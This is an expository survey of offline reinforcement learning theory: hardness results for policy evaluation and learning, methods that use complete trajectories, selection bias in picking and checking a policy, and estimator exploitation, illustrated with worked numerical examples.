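Jia and colleagues point out that the records in this second version come from only the first two steps of each run. Foster and colleagues had left open whether complete runs would make the problem tractable, and Jia and colleagues prove that they don't for evaluation. In their problems, one behaviour policy generates complete runs, the target policy's coverage ratio is of order H³, and F contains two functions, one of which is the target policy's value function. The number of runs required still grows exponentially with H. Unlike Foster and colleagues, Jia and colleagues assume realizability only for the target policy.

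Their construction starts from three types of state. The target policy's action moves a run from type 1 to type 2 and from type 2 to type 3, where it stays. So from the third step on, a run under the target policy is always in type 3, which the data cover well. The behaviour policy nearly always takes the other action, which keeps a run in type 1 or 2 where it is half the time and otherwise moves it to type 3. Type 1 is initially H − 1 times as common as type 2 and remains much more common.

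Each type consists of very many individual states, and both functions in F treat types 1 and 2 alike, so an analyst with single-step records sees the two types as one group. Since most of the group is type 1, the target policy's action appears to keep a run inside the group at least 93% of the time when H = 40. Chaining 40 such steps suggests that at least 2.6% of runs under the target policy are still in the group at the end. Under the behaviour policy, the probability of this is less than one in a trillion. The apparent coverage ratio is therefore at least 28 billion, whereas the true ratio is about 120,000.

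Jia and colleagues show that the apparent ratio, in a model that merges states F can't distinguish, determines how much data evaluation needs in the worst case. If C̄ is this ratio, some problems require about C̄/ε records. In the other direction, a method that Xie and Jiang devised, which compares candidate functions in pairs, needs at most about

C̄ × H⁶ × ln(|F|/δ)/ε⁴

records, with C̄ now the largest ratio for any pair of candidates. Merging can also make the ratio smaller. If every state at a given step has the same value, they all merge into one group and the ratio is 1.

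In this first construction, a complete run that takes the target policy's action twice in a row would reveal the answer, because it shows that the group empties after two steps. To prevent this, Jia and colleagues insert many copies of each step. In a copy, the target policy's action leaves the state unchanged, while the other action replaces it with a random draw from the data distribution. The behaviour policy takes each action half of the time. With 20 inserted copies, only about one run in a million avoids a redraw. After a redraw, the later states contain no information about the earlier ones, so a complete run is hardly more useful than a collection of separate steps.

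The target policy never takes the redraw action, so its value doesn't change, and its coverage ratio at most doubles. (Whole runs do help when every policy's value function is linear in known features.)

### Learning can fail even with a complete set

A complete F rules out both of these constructions, and Chen and Jiang showed that completeness makes learning possible when the data cover all policies. But pessimism is meant to work when the data cover only an optimal policy. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) proves that realizability of the optimal value function and completeness are not enough in that case.

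In their problem, the learner first chooses u or v. One of these actions gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, and the other does so with probability 1/2 + Δ. Each action leads to a random state in its own group of m middle states. The group reached by the action more likely to give the reward leads to a safe end, and the other group leads to a risky end. At either end, the learner chooses x, y or z. One of x and y is good and the other is bad, but the learner doesn't know which.

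| Final action | Reward at the safe end | Reward at the risky end |
|---|---|---|
| z | 1 | 0 |
| The good one of x and y | 0 | 1 |
| The bad one of x and y | −2 | −2 |

The best policy takes whichever of u and v has the higher reward, then takes z, and its value is 3/2 + Δ. In the data, u and v are equally common, and z is the only action at either end, so the best policy's coverage ratio is 2.

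F contains four functions, one for each combination of two possible starts and two possible ends. At the start, either u is worth 3/2 and v is worth 3/2 + Δ, or the reverse. At the end, either x or y is the good action. All four functions give every middle state a value of 1, because some action gives a reward of 1 in both possible ends. This makes F complete, since one step of the recursion turns either end function into 1 for every middle state, and another step adds 1 to the rewards of u and v, which gives one of the two start functions.

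The learner should always take z at the end, since guessing between x and y at the risky end would earn −1/2 on average. It must then find out whether u or v leads to the safe end, which it can do in two ways. It can compare the rewards of u and v, which differ by Δ, but detecting that difference takes about 1/Δ² records. It can also look for a middle state that follows u in one record and appears in another record that shows where the state leads, but such a match becomes likely only after about √m records.

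With n records from each of the three steps, Liu and colleagues show that the expected regret is at least

½ × (1 − 6n²/m − 4Δ√n),

provided that m is at least 4n². With 1,000 records from each step, a billion middle states in each group and Δ = 0.001, this comes to 0.43. More generally, reaching a regret of ε takes at least a constant times

(1/ε) × min(√S, 1/Δ²)

records. The factor 1/ε comes from a version in which most runs skip the hard problem, so that few records are informative. Complete runs would show directly where u leads, but adding steps that redraw the middle state, as Jia and colleagues did, makes learning from complete runs hard too. The minimum then also includes 2^H, and the bound is smaller by a factor polynomial in H.

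In ordinary problems, confusing two actions whose values differ by Δ loses only Δ in value, but here it loses 1 + Δ. The optimal value function gives u and v nearly equal values because it is based on taking the best action at the risky end, but the learner has no data for finding that action. All four functions in F put the value of the best policy at 3/2 + Δ, so the learner can determine this value exactly without any data, yet can't find a policy whose value is close to it.

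The following table, based on an overview by Liu and colleagues, shows when learning is possible with an amount of data that doesn't grow with the number of states.

| F contains the value function of | Data cover | F is complete | Learning possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| An optimal policy | Every state that can follow any state and action | Not required | Yes |
| Every policy | Every policy | No | Not in general |
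| An optimal policy | Every policy | Yes | Yes |
| Every policy | An optimal policy | Yes, for every policy's recursion | Yes |
| An optimal policy | An optimal policy | Yes, with linear functions | Yes |
| An optimal policy | An optimal policy | Yes, with other functions | Not in general |

The fourth row is the setting of Xie and colleagues' pessimistic method. It avoids the problem with u and v because F would have to contain the value function of "u, then z", which is 1 on the middle states that lead to the safe end and 0 on the others. Either the groups could be read from F, or F would need a function for every possible grouping.

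### Estimating values and then deciding

The four-function problem suggests that learning involves two difficulties, and Liu and colleagues separate them. Their method first uses the data to discard implausible value functions. It then considers every environment whose optimal value function is still plausible and chooses a policy, or a random mixture of policies, that would do reasonably well in all of them. The resulting guarantee is

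expected regret ≤ D(λ) + λ × E.

Each plausible function has an average one-step error over runs of the optimal policy, and the estimation error E is the largest square of these averages. The decision error D(λ) is the largest value, across plausible environments, of the expected regret minus λ times that environment's own version of E. The subtraction gives less weight to environments that conflict with the other plausible functions. The positive number λ sets the balance between the two terms.

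In the four-function problem, E is at most Δ² before the learner has seen any data. All the functions agree about the optimal policy's path, except for the Δ at the start, so nearly all the regret comes from the decision.

How the learner chooses an action also matters. Suppose two value functions are plausible for a choice between x and y. Under the first, x earns 1 and y earns 0, while under the second, x earns 0.49 and y earns 0.51. Some pessimistic methods select the function with the lowest optimal value, which is the second, and take its best action, y. If the first function is true, y earns 1 less than the best action. Comparing the worst case of each action leads to x, which earns at most 0.02 less than the best action. Suppose instead that x and y each earn 1 under one function and 0 under the other, and a third action earns 0.99 under both. The third action is then the safest choice,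 even though it is never optimal.

Liu and colleagues give three conditions that limit the decision error. The first is a gap of at least Δ, in every state, between the best action and the next best. If the learner chooses the most favourable λ, the expected regret is then at most (2H/Δ) × √E. In the four-function problem, √E starts at Δ, so the bound starts at 2H and is useless until the data have ruled out the wrong start function. The second condition can be enough for continuous actions, where gaps are usually zero. It requires the value to fall at a certain minimum rate as the action moves away from the best one. The third is a penalty for departing from a reference policy, provided the penalty counts as part of the score.

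With such a penalty, the amount of data required grows as 1/ε², compared with the 1/ε⁴ that Uehara and colleagues obtained in 2023. Part of this improvement comes from measuring regret differently. Uehara and colleagues bounded the loss in reward alone, and for that measure Liu and colleagues also get 1/ε⁴, though under less restrictive conditions on the data.

Three other conditions limit the estimation error. The first is completeness, which makes E shrink in proportion to C⋆/n, where n is the number of records. The second is that the analyst also uses another set of functions, which contains the optimal policy's occupancy ratio. The third is low Bellman rank, meaning that a policy's average one-step errors depend on only a few features of the policy. This third condition requires records in independent pairs, with both records in each pair from the same policy. Multiplying the two errors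 in a pair estimates the squared average error without the variance that squaring a single record's error would add. The data must also cover the optimal policy's features.

Any condition on the decision error can be combined with any condition on the estimation error, which gives nine settings in which learning is possible, two of them already known. Liu and colleagues have not proved that their measure of the decision error is the smallest possible, and they acknowledge that their policy is difficult to calculate exactly.

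### Turning an evaluation problem into a learning problem

Low Bellman rank alone is not enough, and the proof uses a device that links the two tasks. Liu and colleagues begin with the single-step version of the evaluation problem by Jia and colleagues, in which the target policy always takes action 1. Its value is one of two numbers that differ by 1/15, and finding out which takes a number of records exponential in H. They then change the problem as follows:

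1. They subtract 10 from every reward for action 2, and adjust the functions in F to match. All values in the original problem are between −1 and 1, so always taking action 1 is now optimal, and its value is as hard to estimate as before.
2. They add a new starting state with two options. One leads into the original problem. The other pays a fixed, known amount, halfway between the two possible values of the target policy.
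3. They extend the data so that both options appear equally often.

The target policy is now worth either 1/30 more or 1/30 less than the fixed reward. A learner whose expected regret is below 1/60 must usually choose the right option, and its choice would reveal the target policy's value. Learning therefore requires exponentially many records too. The gap between the best action and the next best doesn't shrink as H grows, so the difficulty here lies in the estimation rather than the decision, the reverse of the four-function problem. The safe action in the problem by Foster and colleagues serves the same purpose as the fixed reward, since 3/8 is halfway between 1/4 and 1/2.

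With only the first change, action 1 is always best under both functions in F, so the learner finds an exactly optimal policy without any data. Estimating that policy's value still takes exponentially many records, even though the data cover the policy reasonably well. Adding one option with a known reward makes learning just as hard as estimating the value.

The same device can turn a learning method into an evaluation method. Suppose a learner's regret is at most ε on every problem that satisfies certain assumptions, and the changes above preserve those assumptions. To evaluate a policy that takes a definite action in each state, an analyst can subtract a large penalty from the rewards of all other actions, add an option that pays a fixed amount c, and run the learner. If the learner enters the original problem with probability at least 1/2, the target policy is worth at least c − 2ε. Otherwise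 it is worth at most c + 2ε. The analyst can repeat this with different values of c, halving the range each time, to find the policy's value to within about 2ε.

Under such assumptions, learning is therefore possible only if evaluation is, but the converse is false. Fitted Q evaluation works if the data cover the target policy and F is complete and contains that policy's value function. Learning fails in the four-function problem even though the problem satisfies the corresponding assumptions for the optimal policy. Evaluating the policy "u, then z" is equally hard there, because estimating its value to within 1/2 would reveal where u leads. The data cover this policy, but F doesn't contain its value function.

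This comparison applies to methods that must work on every problem satisfying the assumptions. On a particular problem, learning can still be much easier than evaluation.

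## Why does one checking method need the logging probabilities when its learning counterpart does not?

The impossibility results by Foster and colleagues and by Jia and colleagues don't cover the case where the data consists of complete runs and the set F contains every policy's value function. Both tasks are possible in that case.

*Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL* (Tkachuk, Weisz and Szepesvári, 2024) gives a learning method for this case. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Finite-Horizon Offline RL* (Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan, 2025) gives an evaluation method. The number of runs each method needs doesn't depend on the number of states. But the evaluation method requires the behaviour policy's action probabilities (the logging probabilities), and the learning method doesn't. This is a little surprising,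 because Tkachuk, Weisz and Szepesvári expected evaluation to be no harder than learning.

Both methods assume that every policy's value function is linear in d known features, and that the data consist of complete runs from a single behaviour policy. They also assume all-policy coverage, with no ratio above a constant C. This is a strong assumption. If C = 10, the behaviour policy must take every action at least 10% of the time in every state it reaches, because another policy could copy it up to that state and then take any action with certainty.

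### States where the choice hardly matters

Bellman completeness can fail even when every policy has a linear value function. Weisz, György and Szepesvári (2023), in *Online RL in Linearly q^π-Realizable MDPs*, illustrate this with a small example. Action u gives a reward of 1 and nothing afterwards. Action v gives 0.5 and leads to a middle state, where every action gives another 0.5. The total reward is therefore 1 after either u or v, whatever the policy. A single feature that equals 1 for u and v and 0.5 for the actions in the middle state represents these values with a coefficient of 1.

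Suppose fitted Q evaluation has arrived at a coefficient w for the middle state that isn't exactly 1. One step of the recursion then gives 1 for u and 0.5 + 0.5w for v. These values differ, but u and v have the same feature, so no linear function can represent both.

The analyst can fix this by skipping the middle state and adding the 0.5 that the run actually earned there, rather than a fitted value, to the reward for v. Both actions then get 1, whatever w is.

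Weisz and colleagues define the range of a state as the largest difference in value that the choice of action there can make under any policy. They prove that if every state has a range of at least some α > 0, rewards and transitions are linear in the features. This implies completeness if F allows large enough coefficients.

To see why the range matters, take any function f of the next state s′. Suppose two policies differ only in what they do at the next step, and switching from one to the other raises the value of each s′ by c × f(s′). At the current step, their value functions then differ by c × E[f(s′)]. Both value functions are linear, so E[f(s′)] must be linear too. But two such policies exist only if the choice of action in each s′ can change the value by that much. Where the choice hardly matters, c has to be tiny, and dividing by it gives huge coefficients. (The full proof is longer,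 partly because the later actions that make a choice matter can differ from state to state.)

### A regression target that skips states

Weisz and colleagues studied programs that can try actions for themselves. With fixed data, the analyst skips a state by following the recorded run through it.

Each state gets a skipping probability, ω(s), based on an estimate of its range. In the 2025 version, ω is 1 when the estimate is below half of a threshold, then falls steadily to 0 as the estimate rises to the threshold, and stays at 0 above it. At 65% of the threshold, for example, ω is 0.7. Because ω changes gradually, slightly different estimates give slightly different regression targets. The proof needs this to cover infinitely many possible estimates.

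Suppose the analyst is fitting the value function for a patient's third visit, and the next three states have skipping probabilities of 1, 0.7 and 0.

| Visit | Reward | Skipping probability | Fitted value from this visit on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 | – | – |
| 4 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| 6 | not used | 0 | 1.5 |

Ordinary fitted Q evaluation would use the reward at visit 3 plus the fitted value at visit 4, which is 2.3. With skipping, the calculation never stops at visit 4. It stops at visit 5 with probability 0.3, which gives 0.4 + 0.1 + 2.0 = 2.5. Otherwise it stops at visit 6, which gives 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.6 + 1.5 = 2.6. The regression target is the average,

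0.3 × 2.5 + 0.7 × 2.6 = 2.57.

The target combines several visits by the same patient, so single-step records aren't enough. For the fitted values, the learner uses the highest action value in the state, while the evaluator averages over the target policy's actions. Neither needs the logging probabilities at this stage, because the recorded run already contains the actions the behaviour policy chose.

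Skipping a state amounts to following the behaviour policy there. If the methods skip only states with a range of at most α, this changes a policy's value by at most α per step, or Hα in total. A smaller α reduces this error but requires larger coefficients. Larger coefficients require only a little more data, since the amount needed grows only with the logarithm of their size.

### Testing every guess about what to skip

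The analyst doesn't know which states have a small range, because the range depends on the value functions of all policies. Tkachuk and colleagues (2025) say that learning this range seems at least as hard as solving the original problem. Both methods instead consider every possible guess.

For each step, a guess G contains a number of coefficient vectors roughly proportional to d. A state's estimated range is the largest difference between two actions under any of these vectors. For the right guess, the true range is at most √(2d) times the estimate, so a low enough threshold ensures that the methods skip only states with a range of at most α.

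For each guess, the method works backwards from the last step and keeps a set of plausible coefficient vectors. It fits a regression for every combination of plausible later coefficients and adds a margin for noise. It then computes the gap between the highest and lowest values that the plausible value functions give to each recorded state and action, and rejects the guess if the average gap is too large.

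The right guess passes this test with high probability, because skipping the right states restores completeness. Some wrong guesses may pass too. Let π_G be the policy that, in each state, follows the behaviour policy with probability ω and otherwise acts optimally (for the learner) or like the target policy (for the evaluator). We assume that every policy's value function is linear, so π_G's is too, and its true coefficients are very likely to be in the plausible set even if G is wrong. This assumption doesn't hold in Jia and colleagues' problem.

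Under all-policy coverage, plausible functions that agree on the data also roughly agree wherever any policy would go. So each guess that passes comes with a candidate value function q_G that is accurate for π_G. But π_G may follow the behaviour policy in states where the choice of action matters a lot, and its value can then be far from the one the analyst wants.

### Why the learner can take the highest value

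Suppose half of a clinic's patients have condition X and half have condition Y. A drug cures every patient with X, and none of them recover without it. Of the patients with Y, 60% recover with or without the drug. The doctors in the records gave the drug to half of the patients with each condition. The right guess skips the drug only for patients with Y. Suppose a guess that skips it for both conditions also passes the test.

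| Intended policy | Value if the guess skips only Y | Value if the guess skips X and Y |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Always give the drug | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Never give the drug | 0.30 | 0.55 |

The learner takes the candidate with the highest starting value, here 0.80. This works because every candidate accurately describes some real policy, so its starting value can't exceed the optimum, apart from estimation error. A wrong guess can lower the starting value by skipping important states, but the right guess is among the candidates, so the highest value can't be far below the optimum.

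Choosing the highest estimate is the habit that pessimism is meant to prevent, but here the test and all-policy coverage keep the error of every candidate small. If the average error is at most κ wherever any policy would go, Tkachuk and colleagues (2025) get

J(π⋆) − J(π̂) ≤ Hα + 2Hκ.

The learned policy π̂ takes the action with the highest q_G in every state, including the skipped ones. It never has to imitate the behaviour policy, so this step doesn't need the logging probabilities either.

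The same rule fails for an evaluator because an arbitrary target policy can be better or worse than the behaviour policy in the states that a wrong guess leaves out. In the table, the highest value is right for "always give the drug" but wrong for "never give the drug", and the reverse is true of the lowest value.

The previous section's technique for turning a learning method into an evaluation method doesn't help here, because subtracting its penalties generally makes the value functions nonlinear in the features.

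### How the evaluator chooses

The evaluator knows what the target policy would do, but not the policy's value. It uses its knowledge of the policy's behavior to measure how much harm each guess does by skipping.

Write q_G(s, π) for the average of q_G over the target policy's actions in state s, and q_G(s, μ) for the average over the behaviour policy's actions. If q_G is exactly the value function of π_G, then

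J(π) − J(π_G) = E_π[sum over all steps of ω(s) × (q_G(s, π) − q_G(s, μ))].

The two policies act differently only when π_G skips, and the term in brackets is the value gained or lost each time it does. The right-hand side doesn't involve the target policy's value function, which the evaluator is trying to find.

For "never give the drug" and the guess that skips both conditions, the bracket is 0 − 0.5 for patients with X and zero for patients with Y. Half of the patients have X, so the difference is −0.25, which equals 0.30 − 0.55. For the guess that skips only Y, the difference is zero.

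The evaluator can't average over the target policy's runs, because it has only the behaviour policy's. It therefore calculates, for every step,

average over the recorded states of ω(s) × |q_G(s, π) − q_G(s, μ)|,

and takes the largest result over all steps. It chooses the guess for which this is smallest and reports the starting value of π_G under that guess.

The absolute value is needed because the target policy may visit the states in different proportions from the data, so positive and negative differences that cancel in the data may not cancel in the target policy's runs. With absolute values, all-policy coverage guarantees that the average difference over the target policy's visits is at most C times the average over the data. For the right guess, the average is at most about α plus estimation error, so the guess the evaluator chooses must also have a small average, even if it is a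 different guess.

The evaluator needs the logging probabilities to calculate q_G(s, μ), which depends on how often the behaviour policy would take each action in state s. If the same state appeared thousands of times, the analyst could estimate these probabilities from the data, but when there are very many states, each may appear only once. The evaluator also uses the logging probabilities in the starting state to calculate its final answer. It never divides by them, so it avoids the extremely large weights that importance weighting can produce.

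### Is the knowledge necessary?

Nobody has shown that an evaluator needs the logging probabilities in this setting. The abstract of the published version, *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL*, lists them as an additional requirement, and the paper leaves removing that requirement to future work.

A small change to the evaluator's test may be enough. Suppose the analyst replaces q_G(s, μ) with q_G(s, a), where a is the action actually recorded in state s, and averages

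ω(s) × |q_G(s, π) − q_G(s, a)|

over the data. In expectation, this is never smaller than the original quantity, because the size of an average never exceeds the average size. So a guess that does well on the new test must also do well on the old one. The right guess still does well, since all actions have nearly the same value in the states it skips, including the recorded action. The analyst could then report q_G(s₁, π), where s₁ is the starting state, which doesn't involve the logging probabilities either.

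The new test is stricter than necessary. If the target policy gives the drug to half of the patients with X, as the doctors did, then skipping X does no harm and the old test gives 0. The new test gives 0.25 because each recorded patient either got the drug or didn't. But the evaluator needs only the right guess to do well, and its result is still 0.

This argument is a sketch. A full proof would also have to show that the averages are close to their expected values for all guesses at once, which the gradual skipping probabilities should make possible. If the argument holds, the published method relies on knowing the behaviour policy, but evaluation here does not require it.

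In other settings, an evaluator needs the probabilities. Suppose a website has a million actions, each of which always earns 0 or always earns 1, and nothing about an action shows which kind it is. The target policy chooses among them uniformly. The log contains 100 visits, each with a different action, and 75 of them earned 1. If the site also chose uniformly, the target policy is worth about 0.75. But it is worth 0.50 if only half of the actions earn 1 and the site chose those three times as often as the others. The logs would look alike in both cases unless some action appeared twice, and the chance of that is less than 1%.

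An analyst who knows the logging probabilities can use importance weighting in both cases, with no weight above 2. A learner doesn't need the probabilities, because any action that earned 1 is optimal. For problems with a single state, *Minimax Off-Policy Evaluation for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) measures how much knowing the probabilities helps by comparing a method's error with the smallest worst-case error achievable by methods that are given them.

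The example with a million actions can occur under the assumptions of the two Tkachuk papers only if C is at least a million, because all-policy coverage requires every action to have a probability of at least 1/C.

### Comparing the sample bounds

The following table gives the number of runs that each guarantee requires, apart from constants and logarithmic factors.

| Task and analysis | Logging probabilities | Runs |
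|---|---|---|
| Learning, 2024 | unknown | C⁴H⁷d⁴/ε² |
| Learning, 2025 | unknown | C³H⁷d³/ε² |
| Evaluation, 2025 | known | C⁵H⁷d³/ε² |

The evaluation bound is C² times the best learning bound, so at C = 10 it requires 100 times as many runs. The extra factor comes from how the evaluator chooses between candidates. Both methods must extend their candidates' accuracy from the data to other policies, which gives an error proportional to C^1.5/√n. The learner then compares starting values, which adds no further factor of C because every run begins in the same state. The evaluator compares averages over later states in the data, and extending these to the states the target policy visits multiplies the error by another C. The error is then proportional to C^2.5/√n, so the required n grows as C⁵.

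These upper bounds show how much data is enough for two particular methods. Neither paper has a matching lower bound, so the results don't prove that evaluation is harder. The learning bound fell by a factor of C × d between 2024 and 2025 through a better analysis of essentially the same method. Tkachuk and colleagues (2025) suspect that a different analysis could remove another factor of d.

The bounds are also far too large to guide practice. With 10 steps, 10 features, C = 2, ε = 1 and runs that can earn up to 10, they require about 80 billion runs for learning and 320 billion for evaluation, if we ignore constants and logarithms. An analyst who knows the logging probabilities could use importance weighting instead, which by the same rough calculation needs about 100,000 runs. That number grows exponentially with the horizon, but in this example it stays below the evaluation bound until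 the horizon reaches about 42 steps.

No one knows how to run either method efficiently. A guess for 10 steps and 10 features has thousands of numbers, and the learner has to search through all possible guesses. Tkachuk and colleagues (2024) leave efficient computation as an open problem. The 2025 paper also leaves the problem open for its evaluator, because the set of candidates that pass the test isn't convex, which rules out the standard search methods.

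Both guarantees also require that a single policy collected all the data. Hospital records usually combine the decisions of many doctors, and Tkachuk and colleagues (2024) note that their result doesn't immediately extend to such mixtures. Evaluation would also require the analyst to know each doctor's probabilities.

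## How can one policy be picked from many candidates and still be checked?

The evaluation guarantees so far assume that nobody used the data to choose the target policy. But an analyst often estimates the values of many candidates, picks the one with the highest estimate, and reports that estimate as its expected performance. The reported number is then too high on average, even if each estimate is unbiased.

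Suppose 100 candidates all have a true value of 0, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard error of σ = 0.1. The highest estimate is below x only if all 100 are, which has probability Φ(x/σ)¹⁰⁰, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This is 1/2 when Φ(x/σ) = 0.993, which gives x = 2.46σ. The highest estimate therefore has a median of about 0.246, and its mean is 0.251.

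A simple bound covers any number of candidates, k. For any t > 0,

e^(t × E[max]) ≤ E[e^(t × max)] ≤ k × e^(t²σ²/2).

The first inequality holds because the exponential function is convex. The second holds because the largest of k positive numbers is at most their sum, and each term has mean e^(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and choosing the best t gives

E[max] ≤ σ × √(2 ln k).

The bound is 0.30 for 100 candidates and 0.43 for 10,000. It doesn't require the estimates to be independent, but correlation between them makes the actual error smaller. If the candidates mostly take the same actions, so that every pair of estimates has a correlation of 0.9, the winner's estimated value is only about 0.08.

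All the candidates are equally good here, so choosing the winner has zero regret. But the check fails, because the usual 95% interval (the estimate plus or minus 0.196) lies entirely above 0 for the winner in 92% of datasets.

### Three corrections

An analyst can evaluate the selected policy on separate data, use a bound that holds for all candidates at once, or correct its estimate for the bias introduced by selection. The table compares these methods for a typical dataset in which the selected policy's estimate is 0.25 and the runner-up's is 0.215.

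| Method | Estimate for the winner | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.25 | 0.05 to 0.45 |
| Held-out half | 0 on average | estimate ± 0.28 |
| Bound for all 100 candidates | 0.25 | −0.10 to 0.60 |
| Correction for having won | 0.08 | −0.81 to 0.42 |

The analyst can choose a policy using one half of the data and evaluate it on the held-out half. Jiang and Xie note that importance weighting makes this possible for policies as well as classifiers, though the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the horizon. The held-out half gives an unbiased estimate because it wasn't used to make the choice. If the analyst tests ten policies on that half and reports the best result, the selection error returns.

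Splitting the data also makes the choice of policy less reliable. Suppose one of the 100 candidates has a value of 0.30 and the others have a value of 0. The analyst picks the good one 68% of the time with all the data, but only 36% of the time with half of it.

A bound that holds for all candidates at once lets the analyst use every record both to choose a policy and to check it. Its margin is 3.48 standard errors instead of 1.96, and it holds however the analyst chooses among the candidates. *Near-Optimal Provable Uniform Convergence in Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, by Yin, Bai and Wang, proves such bounds for problems with S states, A actions and H steps. Here d_m is the smallest positive probability with which the behaviour policy visits any state-action pair at any step. Apart from logarithmic factors, an error of at most ε requires the following numbers of runs.

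| Policies the bound must cover | Runs |
|---|---|
| One policy, fixed in advance | H²/(d_m × ε²) |
| All policies close to the one with the highest estimate | H³/(d_m × ε²) |
| All deterministic policies | H³S/(d_m × ε²) |
| All policies, including randomised ones | H⁴S/(d_m × ε²) |

The third row follows from the first by counting policies. There are A^(HS) deterministic policies, and the logarithm of that number is HS × ln A, so the requirement grows by a factor of about HS. With 10 steps and 100 states, the third row requires 1,000 times as many runs as the first. The second row requires only 10 times as many as the first, and it covers the policy an analyst would select by picking the highest estimate. Yin, Bai and Wang prove that no method can improve on the second row by more than logarithmic factors.

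These bounds require all-policy coverage, which learning often doesn't need.

*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) gives the third correction. A winner's estimate must exceed the runner-up's, so it follows a normal distribution with everything below the runner-up's estimate cut off. The corrected estimate is the true value for which the observed 0.25 would be the median of that truncated distribution. With the runner-up at 0.215, the corrected estimate is 0.08. If the runner-up were at 0.05, it would be 0.247, because the winner would then have won even with a much lower estimate.

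The corrected interval can be very wide when the top two candidates are close, as in the table. Andrews and colleagues therefore also offer a hybrid interval that never extends beyond a slightly more cautious version of the bound for all candidates.

### When two actions are nearly tied

An analyst who wants a confidence interval for the value of the best possible policy faces a related problem. Suppose a clinic sees 20 equally common kinds of patients, and two treatments each cure exactly half of the patients of every kind. The records contain 250 patients for each combination of kind and treatment, or 10,000 altogether. Each observed cure rate has a standard error of 0.032.

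The higher of the two observed rates averages 0.518 for each kind of patient, so an analyst who picks the treatment with the higher rate for each kind and averages those rates will get about 0.518, with an apparent standard error of only 0.007. The usual 95% interval then misses the true value of 0.50 about three quarters of the time. With 40,000 patients, the bias and the standard error both halve, so the interval misses just as often.

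The learned policy is nevertheless optimal, because both treatments are equally good for everyone. The interval has almost the same problem when the difference between the treatments is small compared with the standard error, and choosing the wrong treatment then makes outcomes only slightly worse.

Standard confidence intervals require the quantity being estimated to respond smoothly to small changes, and the maximum value over actions does not when two actions are tied for best. Making either action slightly better raises the maximum, but making either one slightly worse leaves it unchanged. Luedtke and van der Laan (2016), in *Statistical inference for the mean outcome under a possibly non-unique optimal treatment strategy*, work out exactly when smoothness fails and give a method that still works in those cases.

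One method goes through the patients in order. It learns a rule from the earlier patients, uses the next patient to estimate that rule's value, and repeats. It then averages the estimates, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Each rule is evaluated on a patient whose data weren't used to learn it, so the selection error disappears. The average is centred on the average value of the successive rules, which is below the best value by their average regret. The confidence interval for the best value is valid if this regret shrinks faster than 1/√n, where n is the number of patients. Ties between treatments don't prevent this, since choosing either of two tied treatments causes no regret.

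### Proposing on one part and testing on the other

Often a user only needs to know whether a new policy is good enough to replace the current one. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) describes a procedure for this. The user specifies a minimum acceptable value and an error probability δ. The procedure uses one part of the data to select a policy and the other part to test it. It returns the policy only if the lower confidence bound on the policy's value, computed from the test part, reaches the minimum. Otherwise, it reports that it found no solution.

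If the lower bound is valid, the probability of returning an unacceptable policy is at most δ, however poorly the candidate was chosen from the first part of the data. The search on the first part is designed to find a policy that is likely to pass the test, which may not be the one with the highest estimate. This favours policies similar to the behaviour policy, because their importance weights vary less, which makes their lower bounds tighter.

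Suppose the website with 1,000 visits, which earns 0.69 on average, will switch to "Always A" only if it is better with 95% confidence. If the site keeps 800 visits for the test, about 720 of them show A. By Hoeffding's inequality, the lower bound is 0.046 below the observed average of 0.70, so "Always A" fails the test. With the same average, it would need about 15,000 test visits showing A to pass. The site would therefore keep its current mix, even though "Always A" may well be the best policy.

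Held-out data remove selection error but don't add coverage. The same behaviour policy produced both parts of the data, so an action missing from one part is usually rare or missing in the other. Estimates of C's reward from the first and second halves of the website's log would rely on the same assumption, so agreement between them wouldn't be evidence that the assumption holds.

### How a learner can exploit its estimator

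A learner that maximises an estimate tends to exploit the estimator's weaknesses. *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions* (Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill, 2022) describes one such weakness in importance weighting. A policy has no control over which patients arrive, but the estimator doesn't enforce this in a finite sample. If the policy disagrees with every recorded action for a certain kind of patient, all those patients get a weight of zero.

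In one example, there are more possible actions than records. In half of the situations, one action earns 1 and the others earn 0. In the other half, half of the actions earn −1 and the rest earn −5. The best policy is worth 0. Suppose the data contain a single reward of 1. A learner can choose the action that earned it in that situation and unrecorded actions in every other situation. Weighted importance sampling then uses only the one record that matches the policy, so it estimates the policy's value as 1. If there are many actions and the learner picks arbitrarily among the unrecorded ones, the true value is about −1.5.

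The same mistake may occur on a test set. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are mildly ill and recover 90% of the time, and half are severely ill and recover 40% of the time, whichever treatment they get. Doctors give severe patients treatment X 99% of the time and treatment Y 1% of the time. A proposed policy always gives severe patients Y and treats mild patients as the doctors do. In a test set with 50 severe patients, the chance that none of them received Y is 61%. The estimate then uses only the mild patients and comes to about 0.90, although the true value is 0.65.

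Making all rewards non-negative removes this incentive for plain importance weighting, since ignored patients then count as zeros. This doesn't help the weighted version, because adding a constant to every reward adds the same constant to every policy's estimate. Doubly robust estimators can have the same flaw if their reward model is imperfect, because a learner can avoid the records with negative prediction errors.

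Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill's remedy is to restrict the learner to eligible actions, those that the data contain for the same state or a sufficiently similar one. With enough data, this still allows any action that the behaviour policy might take. They tested the method on a simulator of brain tumour growth with 30 monthly decisions about chemotherapy. They scaled policy values so that random treatment scores 0 and the best policy learned with access to the simulator scores 100. The training and validation sets each had 1,000 runs, and the table gives averages over five repetitions.

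| Method | True value | Validation estimate minus true value |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible actions | 95.9 | −1.3 |
| Minimum probability under the behaviour policy | 77.0 | 16.1 |
| Penalty for a variable estimate | 77.3 | 15.7 |
| BCQ | 13.6 | 80.5 |
| PQL | 19.6 | 74.5 |

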